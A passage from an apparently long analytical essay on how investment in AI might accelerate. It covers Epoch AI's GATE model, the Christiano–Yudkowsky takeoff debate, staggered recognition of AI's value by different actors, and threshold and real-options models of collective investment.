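
f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) ÷ (log T − log C₀)

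If T is 10,000 times C₀, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another quarter of the tasks that people were still doing at the start. The planner can also make a smaller model more capable by running it for longer on each task. In one example from the paper, a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP can do the work of one trained with 10³¹ if it uses a hundred times as much compute when it runs.

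Once AI can do a task, the planner assigns computing power to it. Dividing that power by the amount needed to match one person gives the number of "digital workers", which add to the human workforce on that task. As in Davidson's model, the tasks that AI can't do limit the whole economy.

The limit on gains from partial automation is weaker than one might expect. Suppose AI can do a third of all tasks and there are unlimited digital workers to do them. With Epoch AI's default settings, and before anyone builds more ordinary capital, output rises by half if the displaced workers leave the labour force and nearly doubles if they move to the remaining tasks. Partial automation is therefore very valuable to the planner, and each further step adds more value.

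#### What adjustment costs do

Without some friction, a planner who could see all this coming would order a gigantic stock of chips immediately. Epoch AI prevents that by making hardware more expensive the faster the planner buys it. If x is the amount of new hardware added per year as a fraction of the existing stock, then

cost ÷ value of existing stock = [(1 + ax)^χ − 1] ÷ (χa)

In this formula a is a timescale, unrelated to the a in the revenue rule, and its default is two years. Epoch AI bases this default on a study of 635 chip factories, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. The exponent χ is 4 by default. Epoch AI chose this value by judgement, reasoning that chips should be harder to scale up than ordinary capital, for which it uses an exponent of 2.

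| New hardware per year, as a share of the existing stock | Total cost, as a share of the stock's value | Average price paid, relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 69% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 188% | 3.75 times |
| 100% | 1,000% | 10 times |

GATE's chips lose 30% of their capacity each year to failures and obsolescence, so a planner who buys new chips equal to 30% of the existing stock only keeps capacity constant. Beyond that, the cost rises very fast. Raising annual purchases from 50% to 100% of the stock doubles the new hardware but costs more than five times as much.

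Adjustment costs therefore keep the stock of computing power from jumping, but they do much less to prevent jumps in spending, because a planner in a hurry can pay ten times the normal price to get chips sooner. If such a model were used to forecast AI budgets, much of the forecast spending would be a premium for faster delivery.

#### How much the planner spends

Epoch AI's GATE model starts from a world that spends about $200 billion a year on computing hardware, based on the roughly $50 billion a quarter that major AI firms were spending in 2024. The announcement of *GATE* (2025) reports that investment in computing may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level at the time. Most of this investment comes before AI produces much of value. With the default settings, the model's planner immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI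 calls unrealistic.

Three months later, Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, gave a higher figure for optimal AI investment in 2025: $25 trillion, about 24% of world output and 125 times the $200 billion starting point. The technical paper puts the world's gross saving at around 27% of output, so the planner would invest nearly all of that saving in AI.

Potlogea and Ho explain the size of the sum by what is at stake. The world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would take over much of that value. Paying to bring full automation forward can be worthwhile even at great expense. Suppose extra spending this year had a 10% chance of making full automation arrive one year sooner, a decade from now. Discounted at 5% a year, the expected gain is

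$50 trillion × 0.10 × e^(−0.5) ≈ $3 trillion.

An investor who could keep all of it would pay up to $3 trillion for that chance. A company that expected to keep a tenth, with the rest going to its customers and competitors, would pay up to $300 billion. That is much closer to what companies spend, so a large part of the gap may exist because companies expect to keep only a small share.

#### The options for uncertainty and lost value

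GATE has an option meant to deal with this, called the R&D wedge. Research by one company often helps others, so companies do less of it than would be best for everyone. With the wedge on, the planner underestimates the return to hardware and software research by a chosen factor, plans on that basis, and never corrects the error. Potlogea and Ho used a factor of ten and found that investment in 2025 barely changed.

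This result is less surprising given how little the wedge affects. It reduces the apparent return to research but not the return to buying chips and building data centres. Extra research spending also has a low return in GATE, since doubling the research budget speeds up progress by only about 10% with the default settings. And the wedge doesn't cover the value that users gain once AI is running. The planner counts that value in full, while a developer setting its budget counts only what it can charge for. So Potlogea and Ho's result is little evidence for or against Davidson's worry that developers may capture too little of AI's value.

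The second option makes the planner unsure how far automation can go. The planner considers several possible curves linking effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can do. The curves are identical at first, but all except one flatten out before AI can do everything. Potlogea and Ho had the planner assign a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it could reach 100%. Combining this uncertainty with the wedge reduced the initial investment from 24% of world output to around 15%.

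That is a large cut, but 15% of world output is still about 80 times the $200 billion starting point. This uncertainty reduces the planner's spending by less than half because a 50% chance of replacing all human labour is still worth a great deal. Doubt alone would explain the actual level of spending only if investors thought full automation was very unlikely or very distant.

Potlogea and Ho list other reasons why people might spend less than the planner:

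- Investors may expect governments to restrict the use of AI or tax unusually high profits from it.
- Nobody knows what it will cost to automate physical work that needs robots.
- People dislike gambles whose odds they don't know, and they tend to assume that the future will resemble the past or follow what others are doing.
- GATE may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main cause, but they take the results as at least some evidence that current investment is too low. This is reasonable as a weak update, but a failure to recognize AI's value is only one possible explanation, as with the gap that Davidson found. They also consider the default simulation's forecast that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027 extremely unlikely, and that forecast depends on the same vast early investment. In its documentation, Epoch AI says that GATE's outputs are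 conditional on the model's assumptions and aren't Epoch AI's own forecasts. It also warns that the numerical search for the best plan can go wrong, and advises users to change the settings slightly and check that the results hold.

### Why endogenous investment need not be gradual

In GATE's first simulated year, AI investment rises from roughly 0.2% of world output to 24%. This happens because a planner with perfect foresight takes over an economy built by people without it, not because of any trigger in the model. If the same planner had been in charge since 2010, some of the investment would presumably have come earlier and the rise would have been less abrupt. In effect, GATE has a single recognition event, and the modeller sets its date by choosing when the simulation starts.

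The uncertainty option can produce another sudden change in investment. The two curves make the same prediction while automation remains below 30% of tasks, so the planner cannot learn which is right. Once automation passes 30%, the planner's confidence in full automation jumps from 50% to 100% and the investment plan changes to match. With only two curves, a planner who weighs every return carefully still behaves much like one in a model with a single switch.

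Real investors consider more than two possible outcomes, and their evidence is noisy. Someone who thinks automation could stall at 10%, 20%, 30% and so on would become a little more confident each time AI passed one of those levels, and spending would climb in many small steps. This smoothness depends on investors learning gradually. If they learned mostly from a few dramatic product launches, spending would rise in jumps, even if each investor calculated expected returns correctly.

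If spending responds continuously to revenue, it should move with sales and fall when they disappoint. If it responds to expected value instead, it can jump on good news long before any sales, and it can stay flat while sales grow if investors had already expected the growth. Stock prices and investment levels give some evidence of what investors expect, but inferring those expectations requires further assumptions.

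### Christiano, Yudkowsky and missed opportunities

GATE's planner never overlooks a profitable investment. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a sudden takeoff, have long disagreed about takeoff, including how closely real investors resemble this planner. Christiano (2018) set out the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds*. He and Yudkowsky argued about it online in 2021, and Scott Alexander summarised the dispute in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

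#### Christiano's argument

Christiano starts from the idea that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Someone will therefore build a very powerful AI, and it will transform the economy, before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one. This gives profit-seekers strong reasons to invest well before the most powerful systems are possible.

This should prevent large jumps. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion, and better algorithms raise its expected revenue every year, from $500 million to $800 million to $1.1 billion. A company looking for profit will do the run in the third year, when expected revenue first exceeds the cost. Nobody gets the chance to turn $1 billion into $50 billion, because someone else would have done the run long before expected revenue got that high. That chance would exist only if expected revenue jumped overnight or everyone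 with $1 billion overlooked the opportunity.

Christiano also responds to a well-known apparent counterexample, the leap from chimpanzees to humans. He argues that evolution selected chimps for survival and reproduction, not for skill at science or industry, so their lack of those skills is weak evidence about how AI will progress. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so he expects it to improve more steadily.

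This argument concerns how long good opportunities stay open. It doesn't imply that spending rises smoothly, because an investor's budget can still jump if spending is only useful above some minimum.

#### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky accepts that there will be earlier, weaker systems but denies that they must have nearly as much effect. In technology, he argues, having 95% of the ideas rarely brings even 10% of the result. He asks which earlier company had almost all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value, and which cryptocurrency just before Bitcoin handled a tenth as many transactions. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, used mostly familiar techniques and still broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

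He then applies this to investment. The slightly worse AI might not produce the exciting result that persuades a company's board to put $100 million into scaling it up. In one of his scenarios, a laboratory has an AI improve itself, gets excited by the result and gives it ten times as much computing power before telling anyone outside.

He also doubts that people respond to large stakes as quickly as economic arguments suggest. During the Covid pandemic, rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had enough doses for themselves. He thinks regulation and other obstacles could also hold back weaker AI, so that it never adds much to economic output. Output could then stay on its usual trend until an AI arrived that was powerful enough to get past them.

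#### Weighing the two

Some of Yudkowsky's examples are weak evidence that investors miss opportunities. Amazon became far more valuable than its early rivals, but investors put plenty of money into online shops in the late 1990s. They saw the opportunity but couldn't tell which company would win. The vaccine example concerns governments, which don't earn a profit by building factories for other countries. It supports the claim that governments might be slow to respond to AI, but is weaker evidence about Nvidia's customers.

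The AlphaGo example is better because it shows that a new combination of known methods can produce a result nobody had anticipated. Christiano's argument assumes that people can roughly predict what the next investment will return. This is easiest when developers improve AI by scaling up a known method, since they can estimate a larger model's performance from smaller ones. It is much harder when the improvement depends on an idea nobody has had yet.

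A defender of Christiano can also say that surprising successes happen in uncrowded fields, and that AI is now crowded with rich companies looking for an edge. But hundreds of companies might be scaling up the same kind of model while only one small team works on the technique that turns out to matter. The defence works only if one can say in advance how broadly to define the field.

Christiano's view is testable. In the slow takeoff he expects, world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year, against a recent average of about 3%. If the one-year doubling came in 2030, the four-year doubling would have to be under way by the start of 2026. So anyone who expects AI to transform the economy by 2030 has to give up either that date or the gradual path. Alexander reports that Christiano himself gives a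 fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

GATE makes the disagreement about investment more precise. If AI's private returns were close to those GATE's planner counts, alert investors would be spending trillions of dollars a year. They aren't, so either they are missing the greatest opportunity in history, as Yudkowsky's view allows, or companies can collect much less than AI is worth to the world. The second explanation probably accounts for a good deal of the gap, because the planner counts gains that would go to customers, and GATE leaves out robots and the slow adoption that real companies face.

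The outcome Yudkowsky worries about most is hard to represent in any model of this kind. If the decisive improvement comes from an idea nobody has foreseen, it has no expected value beforehand, so neither current nor expected revenue would give investors a reason to spend more until the improvement had happened.

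## The case for recognition at different times by different actors

Davidson's model has one date on which everyone recognises AI's value, and GATE has one planner who spends everyone's money. In the real economy, thousands of companies and governments set their own budgets. Under staggered recognition, each group speeds up its spending at its own date, so the inputs to a takeoff model can accelerate years apart.

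Different groups may recognize AI's economic value at different times partly because they don't see the same systems at the same time. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In January 2027, OpenBrain has a model that can triple the pace of its progress on algorithms, but it doesn't release the model. About 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 officials know what the model can do. Investors rush into AI start-ups only in July, after OpenBrain sells a cheap version of its next model. Real developers also test models privately before selling them, so their managers can learn what a new system is worth before outside investors do.

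### AI developers

AI developers control the largest training run, and they employ many of the people who make algorithms more efficient. They respond mainly to their own experiments, especially those with small models, which give some indication of what a much larger one could do.

A developer that already has chips can move them from customers or smaller experiments into one run within weeks. Davidson estimates in the *Takeoff speeds report* that the share of AI chips in a single run grew by about 150% a year from 2012 to 2018, or tenfold every 18 months. He expects slower growth after recognition.

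Money is a tighter limit. OpenAI launched its Stargate project as a $500 billion partnership with Oracle, SoftBank and the Emirati investor MGX, according to *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI later planned 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide. At the article's rough estimate of $50 billion a gigawatt, these would cost $1 trillion, about fifty times OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. A developer in this position can be certain of AI's value and still be unable to spend much more until its partners agree, so its spending takes off at the later of the two recognition dates.

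### Hyperscalers

Hyperscalers are companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. They are the biggest buyers of AI chips, so they have the most influence on world spending on computation. They respond to customers' contracts for computing power and to their own products' demand for it. Because they make large profits from other businesses, they can raise AI spending before outsiders are convinced. Their spending is limited first by how much of those profits their shareholders will let them spend, and then by how much they can borrow.

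Hyperscalers can approve spending on data centres much faster than they can get the electricity to run them. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's blog post checking the forecasts of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) against later events, reports that Meta has ordered ten gas plants for its Hyperion data centre. Meta plans 7.5 gigawatts there. At $50 billion a gigawatt, Hyperion would cost about $375 billion, five times what Meta spent on infrastructure in 2025. Buyers of gas turbines face waits of up to six years, and manufacturers' order books are full through 2027. A hyperscaler that recognises AI's value in 2026 may therefore have the money, and even the chips, years before it has the power to run them.

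Large projects also open in stages. OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates should eventually reach 5 gigawatts, but the plan for the third quarter of 2026 was 200 megawatts, or 4% of that. Dating recognition by announcements therefore gives an earlier date than dating it by working chips.

### Investors and lenders

Outside investors and lenders don't directly control any input of a takeoff model. They limit how much developers can spend and, to a lesser extent, how much hyperscalers can. They can decide in weeks, but the money then has to go to someone who can build.

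Shareholders and lenders need different evidence. Suppose a lender can earn 4% safely or 8% by lending to an AI developer for a year, and would recover half the loan if the developer failed. The lender breaks even when the probability of failure, p, satisfies

(1 − p) × 1.08 + p × 0.5 = 1.04

which gives p ≈ 7%. It makes no difference to the lender whether success would make the developer worth $1 trillion or $10 trillion. But an investor who buys shares that would rise twentyfold on success can accept a 90% chance of losing everything. Shareholders can therefore act on a promising demonstration, while lenders have reason to wait for steady revenue or a guarantee from a richer company.

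Shareholders also differ among themselves. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, could arrive within a few years. He then made that argument the investment thesis of a hedge fund with more than $1.5 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Investors like him can act early, but they can pay for only a small amount of capacity. At the same $50 billion a gigawatt, his whole fund would pay for about 30 megawatts.

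### Chip and memory makers

Chip makers set the world's supply of computation and do most of the research that lowers its price. They look for firm orders, preferably paid in advance, because a new factory has to stay busy for many years and a buyer who badly needs chips this year can't easily promise to still need them in 2032.

Production and research needn't speed up together, even within one company. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* puts the growth of TSMC's capital expenditure at 35% a year from 2018 to 2022, while its research spending was growing by 4% to 5% and its workforce by about 8%. Most of that growth came before the recent AI boom, so it isn't evidence of when TSMC recognised AI's value. But the difference in growth rates is a problem for a model in which one event speeds up both factory building and research.

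For a while, manufacturers can also make AI chips on production lines that used to make other chips. Davidson thought this probably explained much of the AI chip market's growth, which was about 30% a year when he wrote. Once AI chips fill most of the advanced lines, manufacturers will need new factories to sustain that growth.

AI chips also need very fast memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. Memory makers have several times built too much and seen prices collapse, so they may wait longer than other manufacturers before they expand. If they expand two years after TSMC does, many of TSMC's extra processors will be of little use until the memory arrives.

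Recognition takes longest to affect hardware research, because progress depends on cumulative spending. Suppose annual research spending has grown by 4% a year for decades and then starts to grow by 17%, as in Davidson's model. Five years later, cumulative spending is growing by only about 7% a year. Davidson expects more than ten years to pass before computation gets cheaper at the full new rate. If chip makers raised their research budgets only when takeoff began, the extra spending would contribute little to a takeoff that lasted five years.

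### Governments

Besides buying computers, governments can approve power lines and factories, restrict chip exports, and buy AI systems for their own use. They often respond to evidence about security rather than revenue. In *AI 2027*, AI rises from fifth to second on the White House's list of priorities when officials learn that a model can hack almost as well as the best humans. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, another online scenario, China works much harder on its own lithography machines, which print chips, once its leaders realise they are falling behind.

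Davidson considered measuring takeoff from the moment AI convinces more than 30% of world leaders that it will be transformative. He dropped the idea because his framework has no straightforward way to predict that moment.

Legislatures and procurement rules slow government spending, but governments can enlarge the largest training run without spending much. According to Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, putting existing computing resources under one organisation would probably bring AI scaling forward by about a year. With extra funding, a national project could do a run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, instead of around the end of the decade. Its annual cost, as a share of US GDP, would be lower than NASA's during the Apollo programme. The United States had no such project by October 2026, so the 2027 date has probably slipped.

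*AI 2027* has a more forceful version of the same idea. The White House draws up a plan to take data centres from OpenBrain's competitors, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computation from 20% to 50%. The largest run could then become two and a half times bigger with no change in total spending. A model that represents government recognition only as a larger budget would miss this increase.

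### Adding the groups together

Staggered recognition is easy to write as a sum. For each group i, let Aᵢ be its spending at the start, gᵢ its growth rate before recognition, hᵢ its growth rate afterwards and Tᵢ its recognition date. Then

Sᵢ(t) = Aᵢ e^(gᵢt) before Tᵢ

Sᵢ(t) = Aᵢ e^(gᵢTᵢ + hᵢ(t − Tᵢ)) from Tᵢ onwards

and total spending is

S(t) = S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + Sₙ(t).

In a one-switch model, every actor recognizes AI's economic value on the same date. The forecaster has to count each dollar only once. If a bank lends a developer money to buy chips, the loan and the purchase are the same spending.

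The growth rate of total spending is an average of the groups' growth rates, weighted by how much each group spends. Suppose hyperscalers and chip makers each spend $100 billion a year and governments spend $20 billion. Spending growth rises from 10% to 40% for hyperscalers in year 0, from 5% to 20% for chip makers in year 2, and from 5% to 30% for governments in year 4.

| Year | Who recognises AI's value | Growth of total spending just before | Just after |
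|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hyperscalers | 7% | 21% |
| 2 | Chip makers | 27% | 32% |
| 4 | Governments | 34% | 35% |

The total also accelerates between these dates, because hyperscalers' spending grows fastest and makes up a growing share of it. Governments raise their growth rate sixfold but add only one percentage point. Someone watching only the total would see one large event in year 0 and a gradual acceleration afterwards, and could easily miss the governments.

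Total spending also only partly indicates how much computation is available. A training run needs processors, memory, buildings and electricity, so it is limited by whichever is scarcest. If hyperscalers increase their orders before manufacturers expand, some of the extra money just raises prices.

The order in which groups respond to AI's value can matter a great deal, but a one-switch model has them all respond at once. Suppose that once developers recognise AI's value, the largest training run's share of the world's computation grows by 75% a year until it has risen tenfold, and that once chip makers do, growth in world spending on chips rises from 12% to 22% a year. These numbers are close to Davidson's. If chip makers respond four years after developers, spending on the largest run at the end of those four years is about a third lower than if both had responded at once. If developers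 respond four years after chip makers, it is about a tenth of what it would have been. Developers could still make the tenfold increase later, though, and might do so just as AI was becoming much more capable.

### Scenarios with dates

Several forecasters have published scenarios in which groups respond to AI in a particular order. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects private investors to respond first. He expects growing AI revenue to draw many trillions of dollars into chips, data centres and power before the end of the decade, and he expects the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He also calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", so on this timeline the government might act only as AGI arrives.

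*AI 2027* gives more detailed dates:

| Group | Date | Response in the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | 2025 | Annual spending on data centres doubles to $400 billion |
| China's government | Mid-2026 | It starts to nationalise AI research and sends over 80% of new AI chips to one site |
| US Department of Defense | Late 2026 | It begins contracting directly with the leading developer |
| White House | February to August 2027 | It adds security rules, then prepares to seize computing power |
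| Investors in start-ups | July 2027 | They put billions into companies that build products on AI models |

The forecast for hyperscalers was close. Figures in the Tom's Hardware report imply that the four largest had capital expenditure of about $410 billion in 2025, some of it unrelated to AI. Spending then kept rising quickly. Goldman Sachs estimates worldwide AI investment at around $1 trillion for 2026, while a separate model from the bank, based on forecasts of Nvidia's sales, gives $765 billion. Large sums were therefore going into AI well before the rush that the scenario places in July 2027.

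The date for China looks wrong so far, as there was no public sign by October 2026 that the government was nationalising AI research. The shortage of advanced chips does match the scenario. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes Chinese companies adapting to it. Huawei, for example, has designed a system that links up to 8,192 of its own chips into one computer.

The US government seems to be taking notice of AI earlier than in the scenario but not yet spending on the scale Aschenbrenner expects. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump and six technology companies had signed a voluntary accord on AI. The accord concerns the companies' internal controls and outside auditors, so it would hardly show up in a model of spending.

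Even people who worked on the same scenario can date recognition differently. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander's summary on his blog, China recognises AI's value at about the same time as the US government, in early 2027. In the full scenario, China's leader commits to AI in mid-2026, and his spies steal an American model in February 2027. Alexander may have been dating China's recognition from the theft. A forecaster who predicts when a government will recognise AI's value needs to say which decision would count as recognition.

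*A 2032 Takeoff Story* combines a gradual response with recognition by different actors at different times. From 2026 to 2028, AI companies compete for users, who bring in the money, computing power and data for the next model. The companies' spending therefore grows with their business, while China's government responds when it realises how far behind it is.

### Whether separate dates explain too much

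A modeller who can set enough separate recognition dates can fit almost any history. If a group's spending speeds up, the modeller can call that its recognition date, and if nothing happens, the modeller can say the date is still in the future. Because such a model would fit either outcome, it doesn't help predict what comes next.

Giving each group its own date adds few inputs. With five groups, the formula needs five starting amounts, ten growth rates and five dates, or twenty numbers. A one-switch model with the same groups already needs sixteen, because Davidson uses different growth rates for different kinds of spending. The bigger problem is that a forecaster can't use dates fitted to past spending to predict when the next group will move. To predict that, the modeller has to name each group's trigger in advance, such as a certain level of contracted revenue for lenders or of AI hacking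 ability for governments.

A defender of staggered recognition can reply that each group's response can be dated separately, because listed companies publish their capital and research spending and governments publish budgets. Suppose a model predicts that hyperscalers will speed up their spending at least two years before chip makers speed up their research. If both accelerated in the same quarter, the model would be wrong even if it got total spending right. Separate data would also test a one-switch model more strictly than the total does, since a one-switch model requires every group to speed up together.

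This reply works better for companies than for governments. A faster permit for a power plant doesn't appear in a budget, and military spending can be secret. Spending can also be a late sign of recognition, since a hyperscaler waiting for gas turbines may have changed its mind years earlier.

Economists sometimes infer what people believe from what they choose to pay for, a method called revealed preference. Wachter and Wachter apply it to AI investment in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, which begins with the wide gap between existing forecasts. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years, while Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, envisions the industry spending "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". When well-informed people disagree this much, lenders, chip makers and governments are unlikely to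 all change their minds on the same date.

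## When many separate decisions add up to a sudden jump

In the sum for staggered recognition, no group's date depends on what the others do. But AI companies read one another's quarterly reports, compete for the same customers and sometimes own shares in one another. If one company's spending makes the next more willing to spend, separate boards can still raise their budgets at almost the same time.

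### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) used a riot to explain how separate decisions can add up to a sudden jump. He gave each person in a crowd a threshold, the number of others who must have joined before that person will. Joining gets safer as the riot grows, so cautious people have high thresholds and reckless people have low ones.

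Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each will join a riot once a certain number of others are rioting. That threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for the next, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window but nobody joins in. The riot ends with one rioter, even though the average threshold has risen by only 0.01.

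Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe the crowd that riots as radicals and the other as solid citizens with one troublemaker among them, though the two crowds are almost identical. Someone who sees only total AI spending could make the same mistake by taking a surge as proof that most investors became optimistic at once, or a flat year as proof that they doubt AI.

The first riot also grows by only one person per round, so a chain reaction can be gradual. If 100 companies had these thresholds and reacted to one another once a quarter, the chain reaction would take 25 years to reach the last of them.

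To find out how a crowd with other thresholds behaves, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or less, and r(t) the share who have joined by round t. Then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation is small, at most about six people riot, because hardly anyone will start. When it passes about 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100. A slightly wider spread adds just enough people with low thresholds to set off the rest.

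As AI becomes more valuable, companies should need less reassurance from others, so their thresholds should fall. If the thresholds follow a bell curve that shifts down without changing width, Granovetter's equation implies that participation jumps at some point when the standard deviation is below about 40 and rises continuously when it is above that. Differences between companies therefore supply the first movers and, if large enough, keep everyone else from following at once.

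People also pay more attention to some neighbours than to others. Suppose 48 of 100 people have joined a riot, and someone with a threshold of 50% has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom are rioting. If friends count double, that person sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins. Amazon probably gives Microsoft's decisions extra weight in the same way. In Granovetter's simulations, a crowd that ended with 100 rioters without friendships most often ended with one rioter with them, so the outcome in which everyone joins is fragile.

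Chance also affects whether a riot spreads. Suppose the thresholds in a city run evenly from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37% of the crowds contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% stop at one rioter. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave makes the result less sensitive to who happens to be in the crowd. In the crowd that stopped at one, a second person joining on a whim would have restarted the chain.

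### Waiting, then committing all at once

Granovetter takes thresholds as given. A company may have a threshold because it can't undo a large investment. If it builds a data centre too early, it can't get the money back, but if it waits a year, it can still build. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck analysed this choice in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. They compared the chance to invest with a financial option, which its owner can hold until the price is right.

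The lecture slides in Aalto University's *Financial Engineering in Energy Markets* include a simple example. A factory costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year for ever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $200 today. Next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal chances, and stay there. With a discount rate of 10%, building now is worth

$200 + $200 ÷ 0.10 − $1,600 = $600.

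If the company waits a year and builds only if the price rises, the opportunity is worth

0.5 × ($300 + $300 ÷ 0.10 − $1,600) ÷ 1.10 ≈ $773.

So the company should wait, even though building now would be profitable. If next year's price is always 50% higher or lower than today's, the company breaks even at a price of about $145 but should wait to build until the price reaches about $249. It invests nothing as the price rises between those two figures, then builds a whole factory.

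Suppose a hundred companies are in this position. If they are all waiting for the same news, such as whether customers will pay for a new kind of AI system, they will all build factories in the year it arrives. If each is waiting to learn something about its own business, they will build them at different times over many years.

Competitors make waiting riskier, because a company may lose the opportunity to a rival. According to *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information*, a company facing this risk should invest somewhere between the break-even point and the point at which a monopolist would invest. The exact point depends on what its rivals' costs are likely to be. In the widget example, fear of rivals would lower the price at which the company builds from $249 towards $145. Competition also links the companies' building dates, because a company that expects a rival to build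 soon has a reason to build first.

In *The Suicide Region*, Tan applies this to governments. Options theory predicts that they would delay investing in something as uncertain as advanced AI, but the United States and China are accelerating their investment. Tan explains this as a race to be first. Fast spending doesn't prove there is a race, though, because a government that valued AI highly enough would spend early even without a rival.

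### Waiting to see what others know

Companies may also wait to learn from one another. *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) studies this effect in isolation. In the model, some companies have an investment opportunity, and each company knows only whether it has one itself. An opportunity is worth more when more companies have one. Investing reveals that a company had an opportunity, so each company would like to see what the others do first.

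Suppose each opportunity costs $50 million and pays $100 million if demand for AI is strong and nothing if it is weak. The companies with these opportunities think strong demand is 60% likely. Investing now is worth 0.6 × $100 million − $50 million = $10 million. If a company could learn the truth by waiting a year, and discounted the later profit by 10%, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 0.6 × $50 million = $27 million. The company would invest at once only if it were at least 91% sure of strong demand.

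But if every company waits, nobody learns anything. In equilibrium, each company invests in any given period with a probability that makes investing and waiting equally attractive. With many companies, investment trickles in until it either surges or collapses. Adding more companies only increases the number that wait. When companies can react to one another very quickly, the process ends soon, and investment can collapse because they all take the first pause as bad news.

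The surge in this model comes from information alone. Companies aren't racing, and one company's spending has no effect on another's profits. The surge also doesn't have to be a mania. Ohio State University's lecture notes *Chamley and Gale, "Information Revelation and Strategic Delay"* explain that when there are many patient companies, they invest only once they are almost sure of success, so they can miss a good opportunity but hardly ever rush into a bad one.

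The model fits outside lenders better than it fits AI developers, who learn a lot from their own experiments. In *Strategic investment evaluation* (Kirpalani and Madsen, 2023), two firms can investigate a project privately as well as watch each other. This second model has several equilibria, which differ in how much the firms learn and how soon they invest. Theory alone therefore doesn't determine how long companies will wait.

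### Why jumps can disappear from the total

Economists have asked a similar question about factories, which typically keep their old equipment for years and then replace much of it at once, a pattern called lumpy investment. If 100 plants each re-equip once a decade on evenly staggered dates, ten do so every year. If a boom leads the 20 plants due in the following two years to re-equip this year instead, investment triples and then falls to zero for two years. Ricardo Caballero and Eduardo Engel argued in the 1990s that such bunching helps explain swings in investment across the economy.

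Julia Thomas challenged this view in *Is Lumpy Investment Relevant for the Business Cycle?* (2002). When many plants want to invest at once, households have to consume less to free up the resources. Households prefer steady consumption, so interest rates and wages move, and some plants postpone investing. In her simulations, an economy with lumpy plants had nearly the same business cycle as one whose plants adjusted smoothly.

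In *Idiosyncratic Shocks and the Role of Nonconvexities in Plant and Aggregate Investment* (2004), Aubhik Khan and Julia Thomas made the model more realistic by letting productivity differ between plants. These differences alone made the jumps in total investment much weaker, and the jumps vanished once wages and interest rates could adjust. Khan and Thomas (2007) again found that lumpiness mattered only if they ignored those adjustments. Thomas Winberry objects in *Lumpy Investment, Business Cycles* that existing models don't match both the lumpiness of firms' investment and the way real interest rates behave in the data. This is a serious objection because much of the smoothing comes from interest rates.

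AI has far fewer major investors than manufacturing. UBS attributes 80% of AI capital spending to five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX), according to Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027*. If the five were the same size and one doubled its budget, total AI spending would rise by 16%, whereas doubling investment at one of a thousand equal-sized plants would raise the total by 0.1%. With so few spenders, individual jumps don't average out well, even if each company decides independently.

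Higher prices also do less to smooth AI spending, because buyers in a hurry may simply pay them, as the planner in GATE does.

### What decides between a slope and a step

A small model brings these ideas together. Suppose companies require returns on AI investment that run evenly from 10% to 20%. Let v be the return, in percentage points, that AI would earn if nobody else invested, and b the number of points that return would gain if everybody did. When a share r of companies has invested, the return is v + br. The companies willing to invest are those whose required return is no higher than that, which gives

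r = (v − 10) ÷ (10 − b).

The 10 in the denominator is the spread in required returns. If v starts at 10% and rises by one point a year, the time between the first and last companies' investments depends on b.

| Effect on the return if everyone invests (b) | Years from first company to last |
|---|---|
| Falls by 5 points | 15 |
| No effect | 10 |
| Rises by 5 points | 5 |
| Rises by 9 points | 1 |
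| Rises by 10 points or more | All at once |

So the total jumps suddenly when companies' effect on one another is at least as large as the differences between them. Other companies' spending raises the return on AI if it gives suppliers a reason to expand, gives customers useful experience, or threatens the business of a company that holds back. It lowers the return if it makes chips more expensive or leaves too many companies selling the same service.

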